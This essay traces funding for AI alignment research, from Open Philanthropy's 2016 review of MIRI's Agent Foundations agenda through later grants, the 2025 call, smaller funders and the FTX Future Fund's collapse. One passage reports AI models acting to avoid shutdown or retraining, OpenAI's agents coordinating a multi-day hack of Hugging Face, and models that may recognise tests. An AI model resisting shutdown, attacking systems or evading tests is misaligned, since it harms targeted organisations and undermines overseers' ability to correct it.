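MIRI began in 2000 and for years mostly wrote and spoke about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it turned to technical research, on an agenda it called Agent Foundations, about how an ideal reasoner should think and decide. Its topics include how an AI agent could trust a more intelligent successor, and logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that logic already settles but that nobody has time to work out.

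In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer gave the example of the 10^100th decimal digit of π, which nobody knows and no computer could reach. But the definition of π fixes that digit, so standard probability theory gives the statement "it is a 7" a probability of either 0 or 1. A sensible person would say about 1 in 10, and the probabilities for the ten possible digits should add up to 1.

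An AI system would face the same problem whenever it had to predict the behavior of a computer program, perhaps a new version of itself, without running it first. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave his reasons for studying the problem in a reply to the reviewers, Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*. He thought logic was the simplest setting for studying reasoning with limited time, and that a theory of such reasoning would help people build systems they could understand. He did not expect practical AI systems to run on formal logic.

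MIRI's researchers worked separately on two abilities that a good reasoner should have. One is respecting logical relations, so that if two claims cannot both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1. The other is learning from patterns, so that someone who has seen many digits of π thinks a distant digit is as likely to be a 3 as a 5. The researchers found a simple method for each ability, but the two methods did not work together.

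Their later result, logical induction, combined them by treating probabilities as prices. For example, the probability that a certain digit is a 7 is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if it is. The method sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If tickets on 7 stayed at 30 cents for digit after digit, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling them, so in the long run the price has to settle near 10 cents.

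### How the review worked

In its grant announcement, Open Philanthropy said it had asked MIRI for five notable papers or results from the previous 18 months. It wanted the selection to favour newer staff, because a bigger grant would pay for more new hires. Four of the five concerned logical uncertainty, and the other concerned how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

Four technical advisors took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Each of the four written papers was reviewed by two of them. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, asking them whether the results were sound, new and hard to get. It asked the advisors whether such results would make advanced AI safer. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential,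 so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risks, reviewed it, after hearing a presentation.

Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, much of it talking with MIRI's staff. At the end, he, Karnofsky, the lead investigator Nick Beckstead and the advisors met for a day to compare their impressions.

### The verdicts and the $500,000

The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisors thought the papers together were about what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The paper on self-reasoning programs was an exception, and its outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

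The advisors generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Some thought a well-executed version of the agenda could be valuable. Open Philanthropy concluded that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it might fund, though it called this conclusion particularly tentative.

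Open Philanthropy therefore decided to give MIRI $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget, rather than $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy's staff thought they could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

Open Philanthropy had several reasons for making a grant at all. Its staff might have misjudged the research, since few people were qualified to assess it, and traditional funders were unlikely to support it if Open Philanthropy did not. MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem as early as 2001 and was bringing more researchers into the field. It had also started a second research agenda closer to machine learning. Part of the grant paid MIRI back for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

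Open Philanthropy's staff chose the grant amount partly for what it would signal. It was similar to what they expected to give strong, but not the strongest, academic researchers in the field. They worried that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream AI researchers reluctant to work on safety. Neither Congress nor an auditor had any say in the decision, so public accountability cannot explain the doubts about Agent Foundations, but even at a private funder the staff considered how a large grant would look.

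### A forecast of bad reviews

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. Soares stressed that he had not thought hard about his numbers.

| Paper | Forecast for outside reviews (good / middling / bad) | What the outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (self-reasoning programs) | 10% / 65% / 25% | Impressive, though not yet tried on a real self-updating program |
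| *Inductive Coherence* (respecting logical relations) | 20% / 60% / 20% | Correct as far as they could tell, but not very interesting |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (learning from patterns) | 8% / 57% / 35% | Gaps in the proofs, according to one; a day or two's work for a good graduate student, according to the other |
| *Optimal Predictors* (an unfinished draft) | 25% / 35% / 40% | Very mixed |

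Soares was too pessimistic about the paper on self-reasoning programs. He was too optimistic about the paper on delays, as he had expected no one to find serious flaws in its proofs. MIRI accepted that one proof was loose and published clarifications. Soares also thought that another MIRI paper, which the review left out, had at least a 40 percent chance of good outside reviews.

MIRI told Open Philanthropy that, without much more time to discuss the work, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If so, the reviews should barely change a funder's view of the program. Suppose a funder thinks MIRI's program is equally likely to be strong or weak. If weak programs get lukewarm reviews 95 percent of the time and strong ones 80 percent of the time, lukewarm reviews lower the chance that the program is strong from 50 percent to about 46 percent. If strong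 programs got them only 30 percent of the time, the chance would fall to 24 percent.

Any weak research group could make the same claim, so a funder has to ask whether the reviewers could recognise good work. The reviewer who praised the self-reasoning paper evidently could. But that paper was in an established specialty, software that checks mathematical proofs. One reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* knew of nobody else doing anything quite like it.

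The same reviewer complained that the paper's method ran in double-exponential time, which means it might need about 65,000 steps at one setting, 4 billion at the next and 18 quintillion at the one after. Soares replied that earlier theories of ideal reasoning described methods that no computer could run at all, so even a hopelessly slow method was progress. Although they agreed about the mathematics, they disagreed about what counted as success, as one would expect in a field without an established paradigm.

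In its public response, MIRI (2016) called the reviews generally negative and the criticisms reasonable. It added that the two papers the reviewers liked least had led directly to logical induction. Soares had warned that neither paper was compelling alone, and that MIRI cared about how the two fitted together. A procedure that assessed papers one by one was likely to miss that connection.

### What the doubts about deep learning rested on

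The objection about deep learning is that Agent Foundations theorems are hard to apply to trained networks. The theorems describe ideal reasoners, often with unlimited computing power. Engineers who use deep learning do not design a system's reasoning; they train a network until it performs well, then test whether it is reliable. If deep learning leads to transformative AI soon, the argument goes, researchers will not have time to finish the theory and adapt it, and the money would do more good funding research on the systems people are actually building.

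One advisor cited a fix for Q-learning as an example of better research. Q-learning is a popular training method that makes systems consistently overestimate their future rewards. Researchers had found this flaw, corrected it, and improved the performance of real systems.

One advisor thought the self-reasoning paper looked like MIRI's most impressive work but still rated it less promising than usual for safety, mainly because they expected future AI to rely on rules of thumb rather than proofs. The other advisor who reviewed it had similar doubts but rated it about as promising as other safety proposals, since most safety research depends on some guess about how AI will develop.

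The paper on delays was judged poorly for a different reason. One of the two advisors who reviewed it thought this kind of theory was worth someone's time, even if the approach differed from their own, but saw too little technical contribution in the paper. The judgement of the whole agenda depended most on expectations about deep learning, while some individual papers were marked down for quality.

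The four advisors had their own preferred research direction. MIRI noted that they had just written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with two others, and that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund related research. The paper proposed safety problems that researchers could study in the machine learning systems of the time. This does not show that the advisors were unfair, because they may have chosen their approach for the same reasons they doubted MIRI's. Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest and had worked with MIRI, tended to be the most optimistic. Reviewers at the medical school were harsher on work close to their own, so his case, though only one, fits the suspicion that closeness has the opposite effect in alignment.

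Soares agreed with the advisors that people would probably build the first smarter-than-human systems without a principled understanding of how they reason. He guessed that they mainly disagreed about how hard it would be to align such systems without that understanding, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. If alignment is very hard without a theory, the arrival of deep learning makes the theory more urgent. The advisors' conclusion depends on the further claim that the theory could not be ready in time, or that other methods would be good enough.

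### One enthusiast

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, close to the amount it had declined to give in 2016. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by one machine learning researcher, whom Open Philanthropy did not name. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, and the machine learning community generally regarded them as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was so excited about MIRI's technical work.

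The balance of the advisors' opinions still left Open Philanthropy skeptical, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Hits-based giving relies on this reasoning. A public agency that ranked proposals by average score would probably have decided differently, because one enthusiast among several skeptics raises the average only a little.

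The more people who might have written a rave review, the less a single one should count. Suppose a respected researcher has a 5 percent chance of loving a weak result. Praise from the only such researcher to read a result is then good evidence that it is strong. But if ten independently read a weak result, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will love it. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked.

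The enthusiastic reviewer had also read a better result than any the outside reviewers had seen in 2016, so the change reflected new work as well as a new reader. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would not usually make such a grant based on one review, and that this review added to its existing reasons for supporting MIRI. By then it had also made more grants in AI safety, and it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

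### A committee sets the amount

Open Philanthropy instead made the later awards through a small committee it had set up for grantees in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The committee consisted of staff and outside advisors who knew the organisations. As Open Philanthropy explained in *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members read material from the grantees, discussed them, and voted on how to split a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes.

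| Award | Amount | Per year | Who set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | $500,000 | Staff, after the review |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | $1,250,000 | Staff, after one very positive review |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | about $1,330,000 | Committee average |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | about $3,850,000 | Committee average |

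A divisive grantee does better when a funder averages amounts of money than when it averages scores. Suppose five committee members divide $10 million, and their votes for one group are $0, $0, $1 million, $1 million and $8 million. The group gets $2 million, although four of the five wanted to give it less. If the members had scored the groups and the funder had backed only those with the highest averages, this group might have got nothing.

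According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, the 2019 award supplemented the 2017 award and included money that Open Philanthropy added in November 2019. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had planned a deeper reassessment after two years and said it would probably need a stronger case for the research to continue. When it announced each of the two committee awards, it said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

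So the annual amount roughly tripled between 2017 and 2020, while Open Philanthropy's stated opinion of the research hardly changed. MIRI was also growing fast, so the new procedure may not explain the increase. In 2017 Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. In 2020 its funding, including what remained of the 2019 award, came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60 percent of MIRI's predicted budget (MIRI 2020). Most of the increase therefore matched growth in MIRI's planned budget, though MIRI's plans depended on what donors would give.

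MIRI had few alternatives if its main funder withdrew its support. In the same announcement it reported $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, half of what it had expected, and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. About $6.24 million of the 2020 award came from Good Ventures. The rest was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but Open Philanthropy ended its partnership with him, and other funders covered his share.

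### After the grants

In late 2018, while its funding was growing, MIRI announced that it would keep its newer lines of research private by default, so outside specialists could no longer assess that work as they had assessed its papers in 2016. Those lines were separate from Agent Foundations, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that they had largely failed. In 2024 MIRI moved its main effort from research to policy and public communication.

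Ten years after the review, and halfway through the advisors' 20-year window, the most capable AI systems are products of deep learning, which so far fits the advisors' expectation about the path of AI. Logical induction is still the agenda's best-known result, but no leading developer is known to use it to build or check its models, which counts against the agenda by the advisors' standard.

Soares's main claim is harder to settle because nobody has yet aligned a system far more capable than people, with or without a principled theory of how it reasons. A funder could share all the advisors' expectations about deep learning and still want a few people to work on such a theory in case current methods fail. Open Philanthropy funded this work until at least 2020, but its 2025 call for alignment proposals leaned toward experiments on language models.

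## Open Philanthropy's 2025 call and the move toward experiments on language models

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that it would spend about $40 million over five months on technical AI safety research, and more if enough good proposals came in. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) lists 21 research areas, nearly all of which involve experiments on large language models. In December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth had complained that his field was drifting toward problems that are easy to work on. Open Philanthropy did not have to please auditors or a congressional committee, so that kind of pressure cannot explain any similar drift in its funding.

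### Twenty-one areas

Researchers applied by sending a 300-word description of their idea. An NSF proposal, by comparison, takes about 120 hours to prepare. Open Philanthropy aimed to reply to the descriptions within two weeks and hoped to decide on full proposals within about two months. Grants would typically run from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for computing, a single project, a professor's new laboratory or a whole new organisation. Open Philanthropy urged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept the money.

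Open Philanthropy starred eight areas as favourites. For three others it set a "high bar" and advised applicants to choose another area if they could. The table sorts all 21 areas by the main work a grantee would do. An area is experimental if that work is training or testing neural networks, theory if it is mathematics, and conceptual if it is making arguments about future AI or planning a new line of research.

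| Group in the call | Experimental | Theory | Conceptual | Starred | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 3 |

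One borderline area concerns how to estimate the chance that a model will do something too rare to see by simply running it. Open Philanthropy recommended this area to people with strong theoretical backgrounds but wanted them to test their methods on real networks. Counting it as theory would make the totals 17, 2 and 2.

In a longer guide to the areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) wrote that experiments, where possible, are a more sensible way than mathematics to answer questions about today's models. It accepted that experiments cannot settle everything; for example, nobody can try every possible input to a model, so testing alone cannot show that no input would make it misbehave. It welcomed theorists to work on such questions but required them to check their claims on real networks and avoid assumptions that would fail in realistic settings.

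Someone with a theory of how an AI agent could trust a more intelligent successor would have had a harder time. The nearest topic in the guide, under one of its two conceptual areas, is which superintelligent minds would be "reflectively stable", meaning roughly that they would not choose to change their own goals or ways of deciding. Applicants needed a strong record of progress in "philosophically challenging domains", and preferably some link to experiments, and the guide advised them to choose another area. Many theorists may have given up before anyone judged their ideas.

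Open Philanthropy said it set the high bar because such topics had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to" how tractable they were, and because its staff might "lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". It also said its whole list was biased toward areas its evaluators knew.

Although Open Philanthropy gave these areas low priority, it also made a case for theory in the call. It expected many current safety techniques to break down as AI improves, because they depend on the AI being unable to completely outsmart people. It wrote that aligning systems far beyond human level seems to require fundamental research toward a more principled theory. It was willing to consider planning grants of three or six months for applicants to develop full proposals for entirely new approaches to that problem.

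### Whether the money drifted

Open Philanthropy's open calls had favoured machine learning for years. It limited its 2021 call for alignment proposals to projects that work with deep learning systems, and named four areas: measuring risks, training with better human feedback, interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained network) and honest AI. In 2023 it asked for tests of language-model agents, which can take actions such as running code. The 2025 list was slightly broader, because neither earlier call had an area for theory.

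Open Philanthropy had earlier supported theory mostly through direct grants, chiefly the $14.6 million it awarded MIRI. MIRI has since turned to policy, so Open Philanthropy is not solely responsible for the decline in theoretical work.

Nobody outside the funder can tell from the number of grants whether its funding has drifted toward experiments on language models. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a table of funders on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 at 226 but does not sort them by type of research. The funder has not published a breakdown of what it supported through the 2025 call either.

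The traceable grants include both kinds of work. Good Ventures lists $1.1 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory in Berkeley, for collaborations with outside researchers on the call's topics. According to a notice copied by Granted AI, the computer scientist Huan Sun won two grants through the call. In December 2025 the University of Waterloo announced $412,500 for two professors to make AI agents safer, and the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen reported $1 million for research on agent safety and testing.

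Open Philanthropy also funded theorists. In May 2025 it gave the University of Texas at Austin $1.65 million over three years for Scott Aaronson's work on AI safety and computational complexity, the mathematical study of how difficult problems are to solve, according to Longterm Wiki's *Research on AI Safety and Computational Complexity Theory*, which copies grant records. Open Philanthropy also recommended $1.56 million for Timaeus, which uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how training data and network design determine what a model learns.

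Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. The funder recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, which is known for experiments. But its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new nonprofit that treats theory as central to its plans.

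Resolution's founders came from Timaeus and from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, and Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads it. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is certain and that the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Six weeks passed between the first conversation about the grant and its confirmation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to July.

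If Resolution spends only a quarter of the guaranteed money on theory, it will spend $27 million, nearly twice what MIRI received over four years. Spending on theory has therefore probably risen since 2020, although it may now be a smaller share of a much larger total.

Resolution's theory also differs in kind from MIRI's. Resolution wants to prove, for example, that a training procedure would make unsafe behaviour acceptably rare given enough training time and data. It does not expect to prove this for neural networks themselves, so it would make assumptions about training and then use experiments to bring real training closer to those assumptions. Resolution lists agent foundations among its areas of interest, but it will begin with only some of those areas.

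### The streetlight complaint

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares most of the field to the drunk in an old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, though he lost them in the park. Wentworth argues that researchers choose problems they can make progress on over problems that might decide whether humanity survives.

His main explanation does not depend on anyone having bad motives. A newcomer he calls Alice spends months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check. She realises she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. He produces some modest results, feels encouraged and gets another grant.

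Suppose 50 newcomers choose a hard problem and 50 choose an easy one. Each year, a fifth of those working on the hard problem and four-fifths of those working on the easy one get results, and funders renew funding only for those who do. After two years, 2 people are still working on the hard problem and 32 on the easy one, even though no funder preferred easy problems. Wentworth acknowledges that the same thing would happen if the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

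He adds that people avoid problems when they cannot see where to start, and then find reasons why an easier version is worth doing. He blames recruitment through effective altruism clubs at universities, because he thinks the hard problems need people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist. He would recruit such people and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

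Wentworth assumes his central claim, that most alignment research is off target, and links to arguments for it elsewhere. He also says that people other than theorists can make progress on the hard problems, so a count of theory grants is only a rough test of his complaint. Resolution might not satisfy him, since its plans draw heavily on debate, the topic he gave to Bob.

### What has changed since the theory was written

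Some of the behaviour that alignment theorists once only predicted now occurs in real systems. Open Philanthropy noted in its call that AI models sometimes act strategically to avoid being shut down or retrained. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face that lasted several days, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped with an independent investigation. When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI in 2016, nobody had a system in which to study comparable behaviour. A funder concerned about the same risks as before could now reasonably choose to fund experiments.

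This answers the critics only if lessons from current models carry over to much more capable ones. Irving expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, according to Reed (2026), who interviewed him for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. A test that catches a model cheating today may fail on a model that recognises the test. Open Philanthropy also raised that possibility in its call, so the dispute is partly about how much researchers can learn before it happens.

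Experiments also give faster feedback, because they allow checks that a theory of ideal reasoners does not. Suppose a researcher invents a way to estimate how often a model will give a certain dangerous answer, and it predicts 12 times in a million. If the researcher runs the model a million times and counts 11 such answers, that is good evidence that the method works, at least for events of that frequency. The researcher can then try the method on events too rare to count.

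*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this further. Nearly all progress in deep learning has come from trial and error, often with crude tricks, so the post predicts that alignment will progress the same way. It criticizes Paul Christiano, who was one of the advisors in the 2016 review of MIRI and later tried to solve alignment with mathematical arguments about networks. The precedent is fair, but engineers could try tricks that failed because a bad network did little harm. Wentworth worries about failures that nobody notices in time to correct.

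The third reply is that theory had stalled. Open Philanthropy described research on the nature of agency as extremely difficult and historically cut off from real AI systems. According to a comment on Wentworth's post, many people concluded that all such work was doomed when MIRI "essentially declared defeat". The commenter disagreed and considered the broad goals of that research essential to any serious approach. One group's failure is limited evidence about a line of research, especially when few people have worked on it.

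Another reader, in a later review, thought much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is just sensible attention to tractable problems. The reviewer pointed out that the field, including many approaches based on agent foundations, had grown every year, and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of people in MATS, a large mentoring program for new alignment researchers. A more favourable reviewer found Wentworth's account of why people avoid hard problems insightful.

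Since then, AI has weakened one part of the argument against theory. Resolution points out that frontier models can now do research mathematics, and it thinks theory makes alignment research easier to automate, because a proof helps show which results are real. It concedes that its proofs will concern simplified cases and that a model can still choose the wrong theorem to prove.

### Four possible causes

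Ease of evaluation is the best-documented cause, because Open Philanthropy named it. Its favourite area for theorists was one where researchers can check their estimates by counting. The large grants of 2026 also fit this explanation. The Logic reported that Coefficient Giving gave the Fields Medallist Jacob Tsimerman an initial $10 million for an institute that will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco area for a semester. Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. Outsiders who cannot judge a new theory can still recognise a Fields Medal or Irving's record at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. HHMI also chooses people rather than projects, but the speed of the Tsimerman grant suggests that unknown theorists may gain little from the change.

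Still, a funder that lacks expertise can pay outside experts, as Open Philanthropy did for its review of MIRI. It could not have done that for every theorist who sent in 300 words, so theory is hard to judge partly because of a shortage of staff.

That shortage was severe. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* puts the technical team's 2025 grants at more than $150 million and lists two of the team's program officers among MATS's mentors. If those two had handled all the grants, each would have been responsible for more than $75 million, though the team may have had other program officers. After the 2025 deadline, the funder kept its form open until July for revised applications but warned in an updated *Request for Proposals* (2025) that replies would be slow because staff had mostly moved on. When its separate *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed in January 2026,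 the funder shifted staff time from open applications to finding and filling gaps itself. Coefficient Giving still calls staff time the main limit on its work.

A staff shortage favours large grants, because investigating a $100 million organisation doesn't take a hundred times as long as investigating a $1 million project. That hurts lone theorists and lone experimenters alike, so the shortage doesn't clearly favour experiments over theory. A 300-word limit is probably harder on the theorist, since an experimenter can name a well-known paper and propose to extend it, while someone with an unfamiliar idea has to explain why the question matters.

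In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy wrote that many researchers expected human-level AI within a decade. By late 2026, its head of AI grantmaking thought transformative AI might arrive within a few years. The funder made its largest grant to an organisation built around theory, although the 2016 advisors' argument about short timelines implied that support for theory should have fallen further. The likely reason is that the funder had also come to believe Resolution's pitch that AI can now speed up theory. Open Philanthropy had mentioned that possibility in a footnote to the 2025 call.

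The supply of applicants is the hardest cause to assess, because Coefficient Giving has not said how many theorists applied. Resolution wrote that alignment had no large organisation focused on theory, and that experienced people who could found one were scarce. But funders help determine who is available. In May 2025, the month of Aaronson's grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $23.6 million over two years for MATS, according to Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support*. That was about 14 times what Aaronson received, though MATS trains people in several kinds of alignment work, not only experiments.

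The UK AI Security Institute reports that its call for alignment research drew more than 800 applications and funded 60, so a general shortage of applicants is unlikely. A shortage of senior theorists is more plausible, and the $160 million grant could not have been made until Irving and his colleagues were willing to leave their jobs.

The 2025 call probably discouraged work with little connection to existing models because such work was harder to evaluate and staff time was limited. The funder's beliefs explain more of its general preference for experiments, which goes back at least to 2016, when the funder received far fewer applications. That preference was not fixed, as theory funding increased in 2026 when well-known researchers offered a plan that the funder could assess quickly.

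### Smaller funders

Several smaller funders give theorists another place to apply. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives these estimates for 2025, some of which are guesses from public information and may count the same money twice:

| Funder | Money given | Grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | about $1.8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | about $390,000 |
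| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | about $370,000 |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | about $26,000 |

The figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the $351 million the funder reports for a somewhat different set of programs. The other three together spent about an eighth of Coefficient Giving's budget, and not all of that went to theory. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also wants to support limits on AI development, such as off-switches and licences for data centres.

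These funders do, however, make decisions differently. Manifund lets individual grantmakers act on their own judgement and can pay within days. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had three tracks of recommenders in 2025. It added together the sums they recommended, along with one from a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). An applicant strongly favoured by the recommenders in one track could therefore receive money even if those in the other tracks ignored it, as MIRI did when Open Philanthropy's committee averaged its votes.

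The Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, which studies agents made up of other agents, is one theory group that found support this way. It seems to have received about $2 million in all, mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and one of its members says it struggled for money and staff between 2023 and 2025. Coefficient Giving, a larger funder, has since begun to fund it, and the group is growing. The smaller fund's grants kept the work going until then, but they were only enough to pay a few researchers at a time.

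## When one or two donors decide: the FTX Future Fund and Good Ventures

Alignment research depends on very few donors. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest, and most of its money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, so the researchers it supports depend on the couple's wealth and continued interest. FTX, whose Future Fund was another large donor to the field, went bankrupt in 2022. In 2024 Moskovitz and Tuna stopped funding several topics that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had supported.

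### The democratic case against foundations

In *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?* (2016), Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist and a well-known critic of large foundations, describes them as plutocratic voices that have little accountability, receive generous tax subsidies and can follow a donor's wishes forever. A company that makes bad products loses customers to a rival and a politician who spends badly can lose an election, but a foundation that wastes its money faces neither penalty. Grantees who hope for another grant seldom complain.

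Taxpayers also share the cost. Suppose an American in the top tax bracket gives a private foundation $100 million of listed shares that were bought for almost nothing. If the donor has enough income to use the whole deduction, they save about $35 million in income tax and avoid about $24 million in tax they would owe if they sold the shares. The public may give up as much as $59 million in tax revenue for a gift over which it has no say.

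Reich nevertheless defends foundations that fund long experiments. Elected officials rarely back a project that will take 20 years, because voters judge them sooner, and companies need to expect a profit. A foundation can wait because nobody can punish it, and the public can later adopt whatever works. *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, a reply to Reich in Boston Review, allows only that such benefits may somewhat reduce the harm that plutocratic institutions do to a democracy.

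This defence fits speculative alignment work well. A theory of how an AI agent could trust its successor has no customers, matters to few voters, and may take decades to produce useful results. But the defence depends on the donor still being there in 20 years and on the public learning what the experiments showed.

### How the FTX Future Fund gave money away

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. Nick Beckstead, who had led Open Philanthropy's investigation of MIRI, was its chief executive. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, advised it. The fund planned to spend at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion.

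The FTX Future Fund chose grants in three ways. Staff picked some projects themselves. They also held a three-week open call, which drew more than 1,700 applications. Finally, the fund gave outsiders their own budgets to hand out, a method known as regranting. In *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, the fund explains that large funders do not always know about the best opportunities. It started with about 20 regrantors and had more than 100 by April, with budgets ranging from $100,000 to a few million dollars.

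When a regrantor recommended a grant, the fund's staff screened it, usually within 72 hours, mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they gave and how good the grants seemed, including whether the fund later backed the same projects itself. Counting later funding gave regrantors some reason to guess what the staff would like. More than 60 other people could recommend grants but had no budget. The fund assigned people to the two roles partly at random so that it could compare the roles.

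By June 2022 the results were as follows (the totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding).

| Method | Grants | Money | AI grants | Money for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| Total | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

Regrantors made nearly four-fifths of the AI grants. About two-thirds of all their grants were for less than $50,000, which might pay one person for some months. People seeking such small sums have the most trouble getting a federal grant or the attention of a busy program officer. The open call accepted about 4 percent of applicants. Staff thought their other work produced more than twice as much value per hour, and they had no plans to hold another open call soon. Newcomers who knew no regrantors then had little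 chance of funding, because the fund kept the list of regrantors private. Defenders of this secrecy said that applicants would otherwise pester and flatter the regrantors, while others worried about favouritism.

The fund kept up its pace over the summer. By September 1, its staff had committed more than $160 million and its regrantors more than $50 million, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). At that rate, it committed about as much every two weeks as Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI in four years.

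Some of the money went to organisations close to the fund's leaders. Fortune (2022) reported $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement, and $15 million for Longview, a grantmaking group that listed both MacAskill and Beckstead as advisors. Together, the two grants came to more than the total for the open call's 69 winners. Longview was to use its money for grants on subjects such as nuclear weapons policy. Both grants may have been good choices, but no outside body checked the fund for conflicts of interest the way the fund checked its regrantors.

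### The collapse and the clawbacks

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, nine months after the fund opened. The fund's leaders resigned, saying they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" that had paid for it, Fortune reported. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues apologised to grantees and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. According to Philosophy News' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants*, the academic projects at risk included several in philosophy, mainly on AI, effective altruism and humanity's long-term prospects. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for taking his customers' deposits.

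The fund supported hundreds of projects, but they all depended on the same donor. In the earlier example of fifty risky grants, the chance that all of them fail is about half a percent. Adding a 20 percent chance that the donor collapses and takes every project down raises that to about 20 percent, and funding more projects barely lowers it. The fund's published procedure covered possible harm from the grants but not whether the money behind them was sound. A grantee with a $40,000 award had no realistic way to find out.

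Some grantees also had to worry about money they had already received. Under US bankruptcy law, the managers of a failed company's estate can try to recover payments it made in the two years before it collapsed, to repay its creditors. A supplier can usually keep what it was paid because the company received goods in return, but a charity that received a gift has a weaker defence, even if it acted honestly and has spent the money.

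An independent examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court reported in 2024 that FTX had made more than 1,200 charitable donations. The estate pursued the largest first and had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. It judged that the smallest were not worth the cost of pursuing. But Molly, a member of Open Philanthropy's in-house legal team, knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received demand letters (*FTX Examiner Report*).

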